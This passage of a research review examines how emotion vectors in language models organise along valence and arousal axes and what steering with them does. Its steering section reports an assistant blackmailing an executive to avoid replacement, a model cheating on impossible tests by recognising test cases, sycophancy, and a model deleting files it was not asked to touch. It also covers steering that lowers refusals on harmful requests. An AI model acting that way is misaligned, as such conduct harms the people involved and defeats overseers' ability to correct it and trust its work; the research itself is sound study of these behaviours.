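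Some of the 40 components may reflect the stories more than the emotions, because both models read the same stories. The right emotion ranked first 87 to 92 percent of the time with vectors built from different premises, compared with 92 to 97 percent with vectors built from random halves of the stories. Part of the match depends on shared premises. The match wasn't tested with both different premises and fewer components, so the number of components needed without shared premises is unknown.

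Identifying the emotion in a single story is harder than matching averages, because one story is much noisier. Hollowell's classifier assigned each new story to the emotion with the nearest average, and it did about equally well at every model size. From the smallest base model to the largest, its accuracy rose by 1.10 percentage points and the participation ratio rose by about 1.5. In the tuned versions, accuracy fell by 0.33 points while the participation ratio rose by about 1.4.

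The classifier used all the components, so its accuracy doesn't show how many are necessary. A direct test would give it the first two, then the first five, then the first ten, to find where accuracy stops improving. Testing the later components alone would also help. Hollowell proposes a test of this kind, which would show how much the components after the first few contribute.

### The definitions compared

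The numbers below come from different models and sets of emotions, so only some of the differences between them come from the definitions.

| Definition | Question it answers | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Components above the edge for independent noise | Which axes are larger than uncorrelated noise could produce? | 4 to 60 in Gemma 2 27B, from the published figures |
| Components above shuffled labels | Which differences between emotions would recur in new stories of the same kind? | No published result |
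| Participation ratio of emotion vectors | How evenly do the axes share the variance? | 6.9 to 8.4 in six Gemma 2 models, for 171 emotions |
| Participation ratio of classifier distances | How evenly do the axes share the variance when accuracy stands in for distance? | About 17 in Gemma 2 9B, for 20 emotions; 9 to 14 in Mistral 7B, for 16 |
| Gap after the first eigenvalue | Does one axis stand out from the next? | Yes, in 16 of 42 layers in Gemma 2 9B |
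| TwoNN | How many dimensions do the closest neighbours suggest? | About 4.3 in six Gemma 2 models |
| Effective rank of Reddit averages | How evenly do the axes share the variance between labelled emotions? | 8 to 12 in seven models, for 28 categories |
| Clearest k-means grouping | Into how many groups do single comments separate best? | 2 in seven models |
| Components needed for matching | How many axes identify an emotion in another model? | 10 for most emotions, 40 for nearly all |

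## How the choice of words, texts and layers changes the axes

Principal components depend on the vectors used to compute them, which researchers determine by choosing the emotion words, the texts and the layer. Other reasonable choices can change how much variance an axis explains and which component matches arousal, even for the same model.

### Adding words for fear

Suppose a model has vectors for joy, sadness, anger, pride and fear, all equally far from one another. Four principal components would each carry 25 percent of the variance. If a researcher adds "scared", "frightened", "terrified" and "panicked" to the list, and the model gives all four the same vector as "fear", the words still span four dimensions. But the first component now separates fear from the other emotions and carries 48 percent of the variance, while the other three components carry about 17 percent each. The share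 of the first two components rises from 50 to 65 percent, although only the word list has changed.

The choice of words changes the axes because the calculation counts every word once, so an emotion with many names has more influence. Of the 171 words in Claude's ten groups, 41 are in the fear group and two are in the amusement group. A list with fewer words for fear could change both the axes and the 41 percent figure.

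In Gemma, 93 of the 171 emotions fall on the unpleasant half of PC1. This surplus comes from the word list rather than from a negative bias in the model. Hollowell tested this by using human valence ratings to predict where 161 of the words should fall. He predicted that 101 of them would be on the unpleasant side, but only 88 were there in Gemma.

Psychologists have had the same problem with human data. Russell's 28 words included "sleepy", "tired" and "droopy", which help to fill the lower half of his circle. In the 1980s Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and their colleagues argued that words like "sleepy" name bodily states, not emotions. Leaving such words out would reduce the variance along arousal and might leave a gap in the circle. The list of 171 words also includes "sleepy" and "tired", so the arousal axis in Claude and Gemma depends partly on whether such words are included.

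Removing near-synonyms is also a choice. The Google researchers who made GoEmotions dropped emotions that overlapped heavily with others, which left 27. Plisiecki and Sobieszek used these labels in *Emotion topology* and acknowledge that a preset list ties their results to earlier theories. They add that if people had described emotions in their own words, someone would still have had to sort the answers into categories. Since no list is neutral, the best a researcher can do is check whether an axis still appears when the list changes.

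### Random subsets of 27 words

In Gemma, changing the set of words often moves arousal off PC2 but leaves the valence axis intact. When Hollowell recomputed the components for random subsets of 27 of the 171 words, arousal was no longer on PC2 in two-thirds of the subsets. The median correlation between PC2 and human arousal ratings fell from 0.67 to 0.43, and the middle half of the subsets ranged from 0.19 to 0.65. Arousal was also no longer on PC2 when he used only the 45 words rated in the 1977 study.

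PC2 and PC3 explain similar shares of the variance, so removing a few words can rotate the two axes within their plane or swap their order. PC1 explains far more of the variance, so it is much more stable.

Hollowell's subsets also help explain why two studies seem to conflict. Sun and colleagues, using 27 emotions, found no single component that matched arousal better than 0.54, whereas Hollowell found 0.67 using 171. The median across his subsets was 0.43, so a short list can give a weak result even in a model where the full list gives a strong one.

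Hollowell also checked two other explanations, the neutral-text cleaning and the choice of human ratings. Without the cleaning, PC2 still correlated with arousal at 0.62. With the ratings that Sun and colleagues used for their word test, which cover 161 of the emotions in his study, the correlation was 0.64. A third set of ratings gave 0.50, so the choice of ratings makes some difference, but in all three sets arousal correlates more strongly with PC2 than with any other component.

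The length of the list may not be the whole explanation. Hollowell's subsets were random, but the GoEmotions labels include hardly any calm or sluggish emotions, so they vary little in arousal. The two studies also used different models and texts.

A short list doesn't remove the information about arousal from the model. When Hollowell combined several components to fit the arousal ratings, the correlation rose to 0.89, close to the 0.87 that Sun and colleagues got with their supervised axis. Such a flexible fit probably overstates the match, but a weak PC2 is still a poor reason to conclude that a model doesn't represent arousal.

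### From layer to layer

Hollowell repeated the analysis at each of Gemma 2 27B's 46 layers, always with all 171 words. PC1's share of the variance reached its maximum of 43.0 percent at layer 10, fell to about 27 percent in layers 27 to 34, and climbed back to about 42 percent at the last layer. The averages for ranges of layers hide these extremes but show the general pattern:

| Layers | PC1, share of variance | PC1 and valence | PC2 and arousal, ignoring sign |
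|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 29.1% | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 12–21 | 35.2% | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| 22–26 | 29.1% | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| 27–34 | 27.1% | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 35–40 | 27.5% | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 41–45 | 31.9% | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The close match between PC1's share of the variance in Gemma and in Claude therefore depends on reading both models about two thirds of the way through their layers. If Hollowell had read Gemma at layer 10, PC1 alone would have explained more of the variance than PC1 and PC2 together do at layer 31.

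PC1 can also account for a large share of the variance without being a good measure of valence. It carries more variance in layers 12 to 21 than in layers 27 to 34, but it matches the valence ratings much less well in the earlier layers.

Arousal takes more layers to stabilize. When the same rule sets the sign of PC2 at every layer, PC2's correlation with arousal is −0.28 at layer 10, 0.47 at layer 17 and −0.41 at layer 26. From layer 27 it stays positive, reaching 0.67 at layer 31 and 0.74 at layer 38. In every layer up to 26, the component that best matches arousal is PC1 or PC3 rather than PC2. This matters more than the changes of sign, because a correlation of −0.41 contains as much information about arousal as one of 0.41.

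Much of the jump in PC2's correlation with arousal after layer 26 seems to come from the axes rotating. Between layers 26 and 31, the absolute correlation rises from 0.41 to 0.67 for PC2 alone, but only from 0.71 to 0.75 for the best combination of PC2 and PC3. The plane of PC2 and PC3 therefore already contained most of this information about arousal at layer 26, and by layer 31 most of it lies along PC2.

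How arousal is split between components may also vary from model to model. In Hollowell's follow-up, PC2 matched arousal better in larger Gemma models, but PC2 and PC3 together recovered about the same amount of arousal in every model. Reading the smallest base model one layer deeper closed most of the gap between the base models. The apparent effect of model size on arousal could therefore come largely from how arousal is divided between the two components.

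Hollowell counted an axis as replicated only if it was stable across word lists of different sizes and across layers. Arousal met neither condition, though he describes the failure as narrow.

That conclusion is reasonable for the claim that PC2 is an arousal axis, but too harsh if applied to whether Gemma represents arousal at all, because a mix of PC2 and PC3 captures arousal well before PC2 alone does. It also doesn't distinguish Gemma from Claude, where arousal is a similar mix.

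Valence can also move between components. In Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model with 42 layers, van der Ben and colleagues found that PC1's correlation with valence fell from 0.83 at layer 16 to 0.14 at layer 17. Researchers usually choose a layer two thirds of the way up. In this model that is layer 28, where the correlation was 0.10, so a researcher who followed the convention would have concluded that the model has no valence axis.

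Yet the overall arrangement of the emotions changed little between those layers. Van der Ben and colleagues compared the arrangements at every pair of layers with a measure on which 1 means identical, and no pair scored below 0.73. They conclude that the information about valence is still there. The most likely explanation is that some other difference between the vectors grew large enough to become PC1 and pushed valence to a later component. Correlating valence with PC2 and PC3 could test this, but they report the correlation only for PC1.

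### The same models with different stories

Van der Ben and colleagues also separated the model that reads the stories from the model that writes them. Gemma 4 E4B and Apertus 8B, an open Swiss model, each wrote a set of stories for the 171 emotions, and each then read both sets. The table gives the highest correlation at any layer:

| Model that read the stories | Axis | Stories by Apertus | Stories by Gemma |
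|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | valence | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | valence | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Apertus 8B | arousal | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | arousal | 0.20 | 0.43 |

For arousal, which model wrote the stories matters far more than which model reads them. Both models match the arousal ratings about twice as well with Gemma's stories, so the explanation can't be that each model does best with its own stories. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories contain more physical signs of arousal and vary more in intensity, but they haven't analysed the texts.

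Noise is another possible explanation. Each emotion had only nine stories, compared with 1,200 in the studies of Claude and Gemma 2, so random differences between stories add about 133 times as much variance to each emotion's average. If single stories varied as much as they do in Gemma 2 27B, noise would make up roughly 75 to 80 percent of the variance here, compared with 2 or 3 percent with 1,200 stories. A strong valence axis could still show up despite that much noise, but a weaker arousal axis might not.

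The stories' topics add to the problem, because there were 100 topics but only nine stories for each emotion. The emotions can't all have shared the same topics, so differences in subject matter don't cancel out. Apertus's stories also vary more in length (65 to 665 words) than Gemma's (81 to 298). If they vary more in other ways too, their averages would be noisier, and that alone could lower the arousal correlation. Repeating the comparison with several hundred stories per emotion from both Apertus and Gemma would show how much of the gap remains.

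*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* avoids most of this noise by using 1,200 stories for each emotion before filtering. It covers only Ekman's six emotions, in three models that read both text and images. The vectors came from seven sources: stories by three different models, two collections of photographed faces, and computer-generated portraits and scenes. The first two components carried 55 to 75 percent of the variance, compared with the 40 percent expected if the variance among the six emotions were evenly split.

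The source of the material again made more difference than the model. Averaged over the three models, the correlation between PC2 and arousal was 0.28 with stories by Qwen3-Max, 0.55 with stories by Gemini and 0.80 with stories by Qwen3-VL. Across all seven sources, the correlation ranged from 0.22 to 0.89. For each set of stories, the three models' correlations differed by no more than 0.07.

These correlations are hard to interpret because each one uses only six emotions. Two unrelated sets of six numbers have an average correlation of about 0.38, ignoring the sign, so 0.22 and 0.28 are no better than chance. Only correlations above 0.81 would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time. The agreement between the three models adds little evidence, because they all processed the same stories.

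Selecting the texts differently changed the result just as much. The researchers kept only the stories whose emotion Qwen3-VL had identified correctly and rebuilt the vectors. The arousal correlation rose from between 0.25 and 0.30 to about 0.8 for the Qwen3-Max stories, but fell from about 0.8 to between 0.59 and 0.66 for the Qwen3-VL stories. Keeping only the clearest examples can therefore move an axis towards the human ratings or away from them.

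Vectors can also match arousal well and still be poor. RAF-DB, a collection of face images, had the highest arousal correlation of any source, 0.89. But its vectors placed disgust close to happiness, and the images that scored highest for disgust were mostly happy or neutral faces.

### When two studies disagree

Results can differ even more when researchers change the procedure. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) applied one fixed procedure to twelve models from six families and compared their tables of cosines between 21 emotions. In five of the families, the tables for the versions trained as assistants had correlations of 0.74 to 0.92. The exception was Gemma 3 1B, whose activations nearly all point the same way, which makes cosines unreliable.

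Jeong then compared two versions of a different procedure on two of the models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In this procedure, the model writes emotional text and the researcher records its activations. The versions differed in eight choices, including the number of texts, the token and layer to read, the format of the prompt and the average to subtract. The two versions' tables had a correlation of only 0.02 for Mistral and 0.03 for Llama.

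These numbers show that two studies can both describe their method as "emotion vectors from generated text" and share almost nothing. Jeong changed all eight choices together, so the comparison can't show which one caused the disagreement. One version used five prompts with ten samples each, and the other used one prompt and one sample. An average over so little text may be mostly noise, and a noisy table will not match any other. Jeong also gives conflicting descriptions of whether one version ran at lower numerical precision. That could matter, since changing only the precision from 16 to 8 bits lowered the agreement to 0.22 in Mistral and 0.53 in Llama.

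The near-zero agreement is probably an extreme case, but it helps explain the close match between Claude and Gemma 2. Hollowell copied every choice that Anthropic had disclosed, and a replication that followed them less closely might have found different axes in Gemma 2.

### Vocabulary, writers or the network

The axes could come from the English words in the texts, the habits of whoever wrote them, or the network's own processing. More than one of these could contribute, and valence and arousal may have different sources.

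Hollowell's embedding-table baseline helps separate the effect of a story's words from the effect of Gemma's processing. It runs none of the model's layers and captures which words a story contains but not their order.

| | Embedding table | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| PC1 and valence | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| PC2 and arousal | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Cosine of "afraid" and "scared" | 0.960 | 0.987 |
| Cosine of "joyful" and "happy" | 0.916 | 0.977 |

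A good part of the valence axis is therefore present in the vocabulary of the stories. The first dozen layers add little to the overall arrangement. The average agreement between their cosine tables and the one at layer 31 is 0.887, compared with 0.882 for the embedding table.

Vocabulary also produces a valence axis without a language model or Claude's stories. Plisiecki and Sobieszek trained simple word vectors on Reddit comments that people had labelled with emotions, then combined each emotion's comments into one vector. Parallel analysis kept seven components. When they placed 364 ordinary words on these axes, PC1 correlated with human valence ratings at 0.31. PC2 correlated with arousal at −0.13, which they report as not significant. The valence correlation is modest, but Claude's writing habits can't explain it.

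Hollowell concludes that the network has to build its own representation of arousal. This is compatible with how Sun and colleagues explain their weak arousal result with single words. They argue that arousal depends on the situation, while valence depends more on the word. "Running" could describe part of a calm morning or a panic, and a list of words without their order often isn't enough to tell which.

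The baseline doesn't quite prove this, because it tests arousal only on PC2. In the early layers, PC1 or PC3 matched arousal better than PC2 did, and the same could be true of the embedding table. With 45 rated words, a correlation of 0.18 is also compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.45. Hollowell could test the claim by finding the mix of PC2 and PC3 that best matches arousal in the embedding table, as he did at layer 26. If that mix also matched poorly, the case for computation would be much stronger.

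The writer's influence is harder to rule out, because Claude wrote the stories for both large studies. Hollowell proposes having a different model or human writers recreate the whole collection, with everything else unchanged. Valence would probably still appear, since it has appeared in texts by several writers and in Reddit comments. Arousal is less certain, given the results from other story collections.

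Similar results in different models don't settle the question either. Jeong lists three explanations for the shared arrangement of emotions: learning to predict text produces it, the models learned from much the same data, or the arrangement is part of English. We would expect the models to agree under any of the three. Results from models trained mainly on other languages or on quite different texts would be more informative.

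### What to report with a number of dimensions

Researchers who report a number of dimensions should give enough detail for someone else to get the same number. They should provide the full word list, including near-synonyms, and the rule for counting dimensions. They should also say who wrote the texts, how many there were for each emotion, whether all emotions shared the same premises, and whether they dropped any texts afterwards. For the activations, they should give the model, its numerical precision, the layer, the tokens included in the average, and anything they subtracted, removed or rescaled.

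A paper that names an axis should also say which human ratings the researchers used, how many words had ratings, and whether they chose the component and layer before looking at the correlations. The highest correlation among 40 layers will usually be higher than the correlation at a layer chosen in advance.

Researchers should also show how much the number changes when they draw random subsets of the words, use a different writer for the texts or read neighbouring layers. For Gemma, a complete statement would be that PC1 and PC2 account for 40.1 percent of the variance at layer 31 of the 27B base model, for Anthropic's 171 words, using 1,200 stories by Claude per word and with the neutral-text axes removed.

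## What low explained variance means for steering

Figures for explained variance, such as Gemma's 40 percent and Claude's 41 percent, don't show how much of a model's emotional behaviour steering can control. Steering along two axes that explain 41 percent of the variance among emotion vectors could control anywhere from none to all of a particular behaviour. The effect depends on how the rest of the model responds when an activation changes, which explained variance doesn't measure.

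### The effect of a small push

Suppose $B(x)$ is the log-odds that a model refuses a request when one of its activations is $x$. Steering adds a vector $s$ of length one, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$. For a small $\alpha$,

$$B(x+\alpha s)\approx B(x)+\alpha\,(g\cdot s)$$

where $g$, the behaviour's *sensitivity*, lists how quickly $B$ changes as each coordinate of the activation increases. The dot product is largest when $s$ points the same way as $g$, and zero when the two are perpendicular.

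This formula does not include the variance among emotion vectors. A different word list would change the shares of variance, but the same vector $s$ would have the same effect on refusals.

Any emotion vector $v$ is the sum of its projection onto the plane of PC1 and PC2, $a$, and a remainder, $b$. Its effect is therefore $g\cdot a+g\cdot b$. For a typical vector of length one in Gemma, $a$ has a length of about 0.63 and $b$ a length of about 0.77. Imagine one behaviour that is sensitive only to valence, taking PC1 to be valence, and another that is sensitive only to something in the remainder. The table gives each effect relative to that of the whole vector:

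| Steering vector | Behaviour sensitive only to valence | Behaviour sensitive only to the remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Whole emotion vector | 1 | 1 |
| Plane part, original length | 1 | 0 |
| Remainder, original length | 0 | 1 |
| Plane part, stretched to length one | 1.6 | 0 |
| Remainder, stretched to length one | 0 | 1.3 |

Both behaviours could exist in the same model, with the same 40 percent. Real behaviours probably depend on both parts, whose effects can oppose each other. If the plane part raises the log-odds of refusal by 3 and the remainder lowers them by 2, the whole vector raises them by 1. It then makes little sense to ask what percentage of the effect comes from the plane.

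The 41 percent would be right in one special case. If a researcher steers with all 171 emotion vectors in turn, at their original lengths, the variance of the effects is

$$\alpha^2\sum_k \lambda_k\,(g\cdot p_k)^2$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the eigenvalue of component $p_k$. If the behaviour is equally sensitive to every component, PC1 and PC2 produce 41 percent of this variance in Claude. If it is three times as sensitive to those two as to the others, they produce 86 percent. If it is a third as sensitive, they produce 7 percent. The variance shares alone can't tell a researcher which of these cases applies, so the question needs steering experiments.

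### Claude's preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, then used the choices to give each activity an Elo score, as in chess ratings. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. They also measured how strongly each emotion vector was active while the model read about each activity. Activation along the "blissful" vector correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and activation along the "hostile" vector at −0.74.

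The researchers then steered with 35 of the vectors, one at a time, while the model read half of the activities, and left the other half unsteered as a control. Steering with "blissful" raised the steered activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale used in chess, an activity that had won half its comparisons with a rival would win about 77 percent of them with "blissful" and 15 percent with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors, the size of the steering effect correlated at 0.85 with the vector's earlier correlation with preference.

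The steering results are good evidence that the vectors influence Claude's stated preferences, but they don't test whether two axes are enough. "Blissful" and "hostile" are at opposite ends of valence, so the 35 effects might follow valence just as closely. One could check this with the existing results by predicting the 35 Elo changes from each vector's position on PC1 and PC2, then seeing whether adding PC3 and later components improves the predictions for vectors left out of the fit.

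A more direct test would be to steer along PC1, the valence axis. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026), a philosopher's review of the evidence for pleasant and unpleasant states in language models, notes that Sofroniew and colleagues steered only with the vectors for specific emotions. Their experiments therefore don't show what the valence axis does by itself.

### Blackmail and cheating on tests

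In the blackmail test, an AI assistant reads company emails and learns that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the final version was so aware of being tested that it never blackmailed him. They give steering strengths as fractions of the average length of an activation.

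| Steering vector | Strength | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Desperate | +0.05 | 72% |
| Desperate | −0.05 | 0% |
| Calm | +0.05 | 0% |
| Calm | −0.05 | 66% |

A similar pattern appeared in seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The model could report this or cheat, for example by writing code that recognised the test cases. Raising the steering strength of "desperate" from −0.1 to +0.1 increased the rate of cheating from about 5 to about 70 percent. Raising "calm" over the same range reduced it from about 65 to about 10 percent.

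Two axes, pleasantness and activation, can explain why steering with the calm and desperation vectors should have opposite effects. Calm is pleasant and inactive, while desperation is unpleasant and activated. Separating the effect of these two axes from that of the remaining dimensions requires testing other emotions.

Steering towards "happy" and steering towards "sad" both lowered the blackmail rate. Sofroniew and colleagues rightly conclude that valence alone doesn't drive the behaviour, but the result is weaker evidence against valence and arousal together. Blackmail might depend on a line in the valence-arousal plane that runs from calm to desperate. Happy and sad could both lie near the middle of that line, since happiness is usually higher in arousal than sadness, and steering towards either would then have little effect. The small decreases might come from the disruption that any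 added vector causes. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how large that disruption is.

The results for "nervous" are harder to explain with two dimensions. Subtracting the "nervous" vector raised the blackmail rate, while subtracting "desperate" lowered it. Nervousness and desperation are both unpleasant and activated, so subtracting either should have a similar effect if only those two dimensions mattered. With "nervous" subtracted, the model sounded confident and expressed few moral reservations. The difference between nervousness and desperation seems to matter more here than what they share, although a firm conclusion would need the two vectors' exact positions on PC1 and PC2.

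A rate can also be misleading. Steering with the "angry" vector increased blackmail up to a strength of about +0.025, after which blackmail declined. At +0.1 the model told the entire company about the affair, which isn't blackmail because the model had nothing left to threaten to reveal. From the blackmail rate alone, a reader might think that strong anger had made the model safer.

Steering can also change what a model does without changing how it sounds. On a task about adding up lists of numbers, the unsteered model cheated 30 percent of the time. Adding "desperate" or subtracting "calm", each at a strength of 0.05, raised this to 100 percent. The example with "desperate" added shows no visible emotion, while the one with "calm" subtracted is full of capital letters and interruptions. Tone and cheating evidently respond differently to steering, so a pair of axes that controls one may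 not control the other.

Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users to please them, follows valence more closely. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made Claude more sycophantic, and subtracting it made Claude less sycophantic but harsher. Adding the "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" vector also made Claude harsher, with mixed effects on sycophancy.

### The same emotions with the opposite effect

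How sensitive a behaviour is to steering can differ between situations and models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a technical report from April 2026, describes an earlier version of the model that sometimes took destructive actions during programming work, such as deleting files it hadn't been asked to delete. The researchers cut off real transcripts just before the destructive step and had the model continue them under steering.

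Steering with vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions more likely, while vectors for frustration and paranoia made them less likely. This is nearly the reverse of the blackmail result, in which "calm" prevented blackmail. Anthropic found that the model stopped to think before acting less often under the pleasant vectors, and suggests that the unpleasant ones make it pause and consider the risks.

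Vectors for character traits such as "cautious" and "analytical" had the same protective effect as vectors for unpleasant emotions. The model's tendency to deliberate may therefore matter more directly than valence, and the emotion vectors may work by changing that tendency. In any case, no fixed setting of valence and arousal makes a model well behaved in every situation. Adding more axes wouldn't solve this problem, because it comes from the change in sensitivity.

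### Steering along two fitted axes

Sun and colleagues steered models directly along valence and arousal directions that they had fitted to each model's own ratings of emotion words. To measure the effect on tone, they steered Llama 3.1 8B as it answered 130 neutral prompts, such as a request to describe someone opening a letter, and had other programs score the replies from 1 to 5. Steering towards pleasant valence raised the valence score by as much as 0.75, and steering the other way lowered it by as much as 0.73. Steering towards high arousal raised the arousal score by 0.50, but steering towards low arousal lowered it by only 0.16.

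Steering along the axes also affected refusals. Llama refused about 87 percent of the harmful requests in HarmBench without steering, and about 5 percent at the highest arousal setting. Across the refusal tests, 29 to 71 percent of replies under the strongest arousal steering were abnormal text, so much of that drop may come from Llama failing to write normally rather than agreeing to the requests. Much weaker steering left the text almost entirely normal, but reduced refusals only to 82.5 percent. Steering towards low arousal made Llama refuse more often, including when the questions were harmless.

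The cleanest result comes from Qwen3 14B. Its refusal rate on HarmBench ranged from 67 to 95.5 percent between the two ends of the arousal axis, with under 1 percent abnormal text. The steering strengths were about seven times those used for Llama, but strengths aren't comparable across models.

The researchers measured sycophancy as how often Llama's answer to an opinion question matched the user's stated view. On political questions, the rate was 78 percent without steering, 61 percent when steered toward low arousal and 84 percent when steered toward high arousal. On philosophy questions, steering arousal changed the rate by only a few points. Steering toward unpleasant valence lowered the rate on political questions to 47 percent. But a model that answers two-option questions at random would agree with the user about half the time, so this drop could partly reflect confusion.

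These results show that a plane can influence behaviour even when it explains little of the variance. In Llama, the plane contains only about 14 percent of a typical emotion vector's squared length, if the fitted circle has the meaning suggested earlier. Steering along arousal has clear effects even though no single component matches it well.

### What the random directions can show

Sun and colleagues steered along nine random pairs of directions as controls: three in the valence-arousal plane, three perpendicular to it and three from the whole space. None had much effect on refusal or sycophancy.

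Steering in random directions outside the plane had little effect, so the effects inside it don't come from simply disturbing the model. The rest of each emotion vector, which lies outside the plane, could still affect behaviour. Llama's activations have 4,096 coordinates, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.016. Even if a behaviour depended heavily on the difference between fear and anger, a random direction would almost always overlap too little with that difference to reveal it.

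The flat results inside the plane are puzzling. A random direction within the plane mixes valence and arousal, usually with a good deal of arousal. If arousal controls refusal, most of these directions should too. Sun and colleagues say that all nine were flat, so the result can't be due to opposite effects cancelling in an average over the three directions. They don't offer an explanation.

### Six emotions that all raise refusal

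Sun and colleagues also steered Llama with vectors for single emotions. The table shows refusal rates on HarmBench at the same modest strength, next to Llama's own ratings of the emotions:

| Steering vector | Valence | Arousal | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 86.5% |
| Towards high arousal | | | 82.5% |
| Joy | 0.90 | 0.87 | 91.5% |
| Excitement | 0.87 | 0.93 | 90.5% |
| Fear | −0.70 | 0.80 | 90.5% |
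| Anger | −0.67 | 0.87 | 93.5% |
| Disgust | −0.80 | 0.73 | 93.0% |
| Sadness | −0.80 | −0.60 | 93.0% |

Steering toward any of the six emotions raises refusals, even though five are high in arousal, which should lower them. Doubling the steering strength raises refusal rates to between 94 and 96 percent. Sun and colleagues say one would expect this if each emotion vector mixes valence with arousal. But joy and sadness are nearly opposite on both axes, so small pushes toward each in the valence-arousal plane should move refusals in opposite directions.

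The explanation may be something that all six vectors share. Each is a difference from neutral comments, so it includes what separates emotional from neutral text as well as what separates one emotion from another. If emotional text in general makes Llama refuse more, every vector would have that effect. Subtracting the average over all the emotions would remove the shared part. Without that step, these results show that two axes don't predict the effect of an emotion vector, but not that differences between emotions are the reason.

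Sun and colleagues prefer the two axes to single emotions because the axes affect refusal and sycophancy more consistently. This is a reasonable case for arousal, but single emotions can also have strong effects. On their politics questions, subtracting the fear vector lowered sycophancy by 21 points, compared with 17 for arousal.

### An explanation based on words

Sun and colleagues suggest that arousal is linked to refusals through individual words, an account they call *lexical mediation*. Refusals tend to begin with "I can't" and helpful answers with words such as "Here". Each word in a model's vocabulary has a vector that helps determine its score as the next word, and the vectors for typical refusal words lie slightly towards unpleasant valence and low arousal. Pushing activations in the opposite direction makes those words less likely, and the rest of the reply follows from its opening.

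Interfering with the model's scores for 21 words typical of refusing or complying reduced refusals on HarmBench from 86.5 to 26 percent without any steering. The same interference with 21 random words changed nothing.

It is less clear that they explain the steering effect. With the interference, a push towards low arousal still raised refusals from 26 to 44 percent, compared with a rise from 86.5 to 90 percent without it. The second rise was smaller partly because a rate of 86.5 percent has little room to increase. The steering could also have changed the words' scores at the start of the reply, before the interference took effect.

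The positions of the words don't fit the account well either. On average, words typical of refusing and complying differ by about 0.023 on valence but only about 0.007 on arousal. If the account were complete, valence should have the stronger and more consistent effect on refusals, but arousal had the more consistent effect in the experiments.

Refusal also depends on directions far from the valence-arousal plane, and one of them affects it more strongly than arousal does. Other researchers derived this direction by comparing harmful with harmless requests. It lies 86.5 degrees from the plane, so less than half a percent of its squared length is in the plane. Steering along it reduced the refusal rate on HarmBench to 2 percent, compared with about 59 percent for arousal at the same strength.

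### When the push isn't small

When Sun and colleagues pushed valence up, the arousal of the text rose by 0.49, and when they pushed valence down, arousal rose by 0.22, although the formula for a small push predicts that reversing a steering vector will reverse its effect. They point out that people also tend to rate strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant language as more arousing, which fits the V shape that Choi and Weber found.

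Choi and Weber ran a steering experiment of their own in an appendix to *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*. They steered Llama 3 70B along directions that separate joy from anger, while asking it only to write one sentence. Three people, who didn't know which way the researchers had steered, rated the sentences from 1 to 10:

| | Valence | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
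| Towards joy | 7.29 | 8.45 |
| Towards anger | 1.08 | 2.43 |

The gap in valence is over six points, but the anger sentences were barely readable, even though the same steering strength gave fluent text in the other direction. About 40 percent of the recognisable words in the anger sentences were swear words. Choi and Weber suspected that the straight path from joy to anger passes through activations the model never normally has, so they also tried combining a push towards neutral with a push from neutral to the target. The anger sentences then contained slightly more real words, but readers found them no more coherent.

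A large steering effect can therefore include damage to the model. In a comparison of the plane with the remainder, either could seem to control a behaviour only because it makes the text incoherent at a lower steering strength.

### An axis found through reward

In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) started from reward and punishment rather than from emotions. They trained small language models to move through a text maze in which one emoji brought a reward and another a punishment, using emoji without pleasant or unpleasant associations. They then compared the models' activations on paths that ended in reward, punishment or neither, and extracted one vector for reward and another for punishment. The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions, so together they roughly form a single axis.

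Steering with the punishment vector made models speak more negatively, doubt their answers, refuse more often and keep going back over their reasoning, even on tasks unrelated to the maze. The reward vector had the opposite effects. Both vectors also worked in models that had never seen the maze, so the axis must exist before the maze training. Han and colleagues call it a *functional welfare* axis, an estimate of how well things are going for the system relative to its goals, and do not claim that the model experiences anything. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, a conference version of the same work, reports that the effects hold across model families and largely persist when ordinary supervised training replaces reward.

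This is strong evidence that a single axis can matter for many behaviours at once, but much weaker evidence that PC1 does. The reward and punishment vectors fall on the pleasant and unpleasant sides of PC1, but Williams reports a cosine of only 0.12 between the welfare axis and PC1. That is more than chance would usually give in a space with thousands of dimensions, but it means PC1 accounts for only about 1.4 percent of the welfare axis's squared length.

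An axis can sort emotions by valence even if it is only weakly aligned with PC1. An emotion's position along the axis depends only on the part of the axis that lies in the space of emotion vectors. If that part runs mostly along PC1, the axis will sort emotions by valence, however small the part is. The other 98.6 percent of the axis could produce most of the changes in behaviour, and only steering with the two parts separately would show whether it does.

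### Steering with the plane and the remainder separately

The same approach would settle whether two axes are enough for emotion vectors. A researcher would split each vector into its projection onto the plane of PC1 and PC2 and the remainder, then steer with each part and with the whole vector, all scaled to the same length. This would show which part has more effect at a given length. Repeating the test with both parts at their original lengths would show how much each contributes to the whole vector's effect. If the two contributions don't add up to that effect, the steering is too strong for the formula to hold.

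One control would be random directions of the same length. A better control would be random mixtures of the components after PC2, with the same variances as in the real vectors. If these mixtures changed behaviour as much as the real remainders did, the effect wouldn't be due to the specific content of an emotion such as nervousness.

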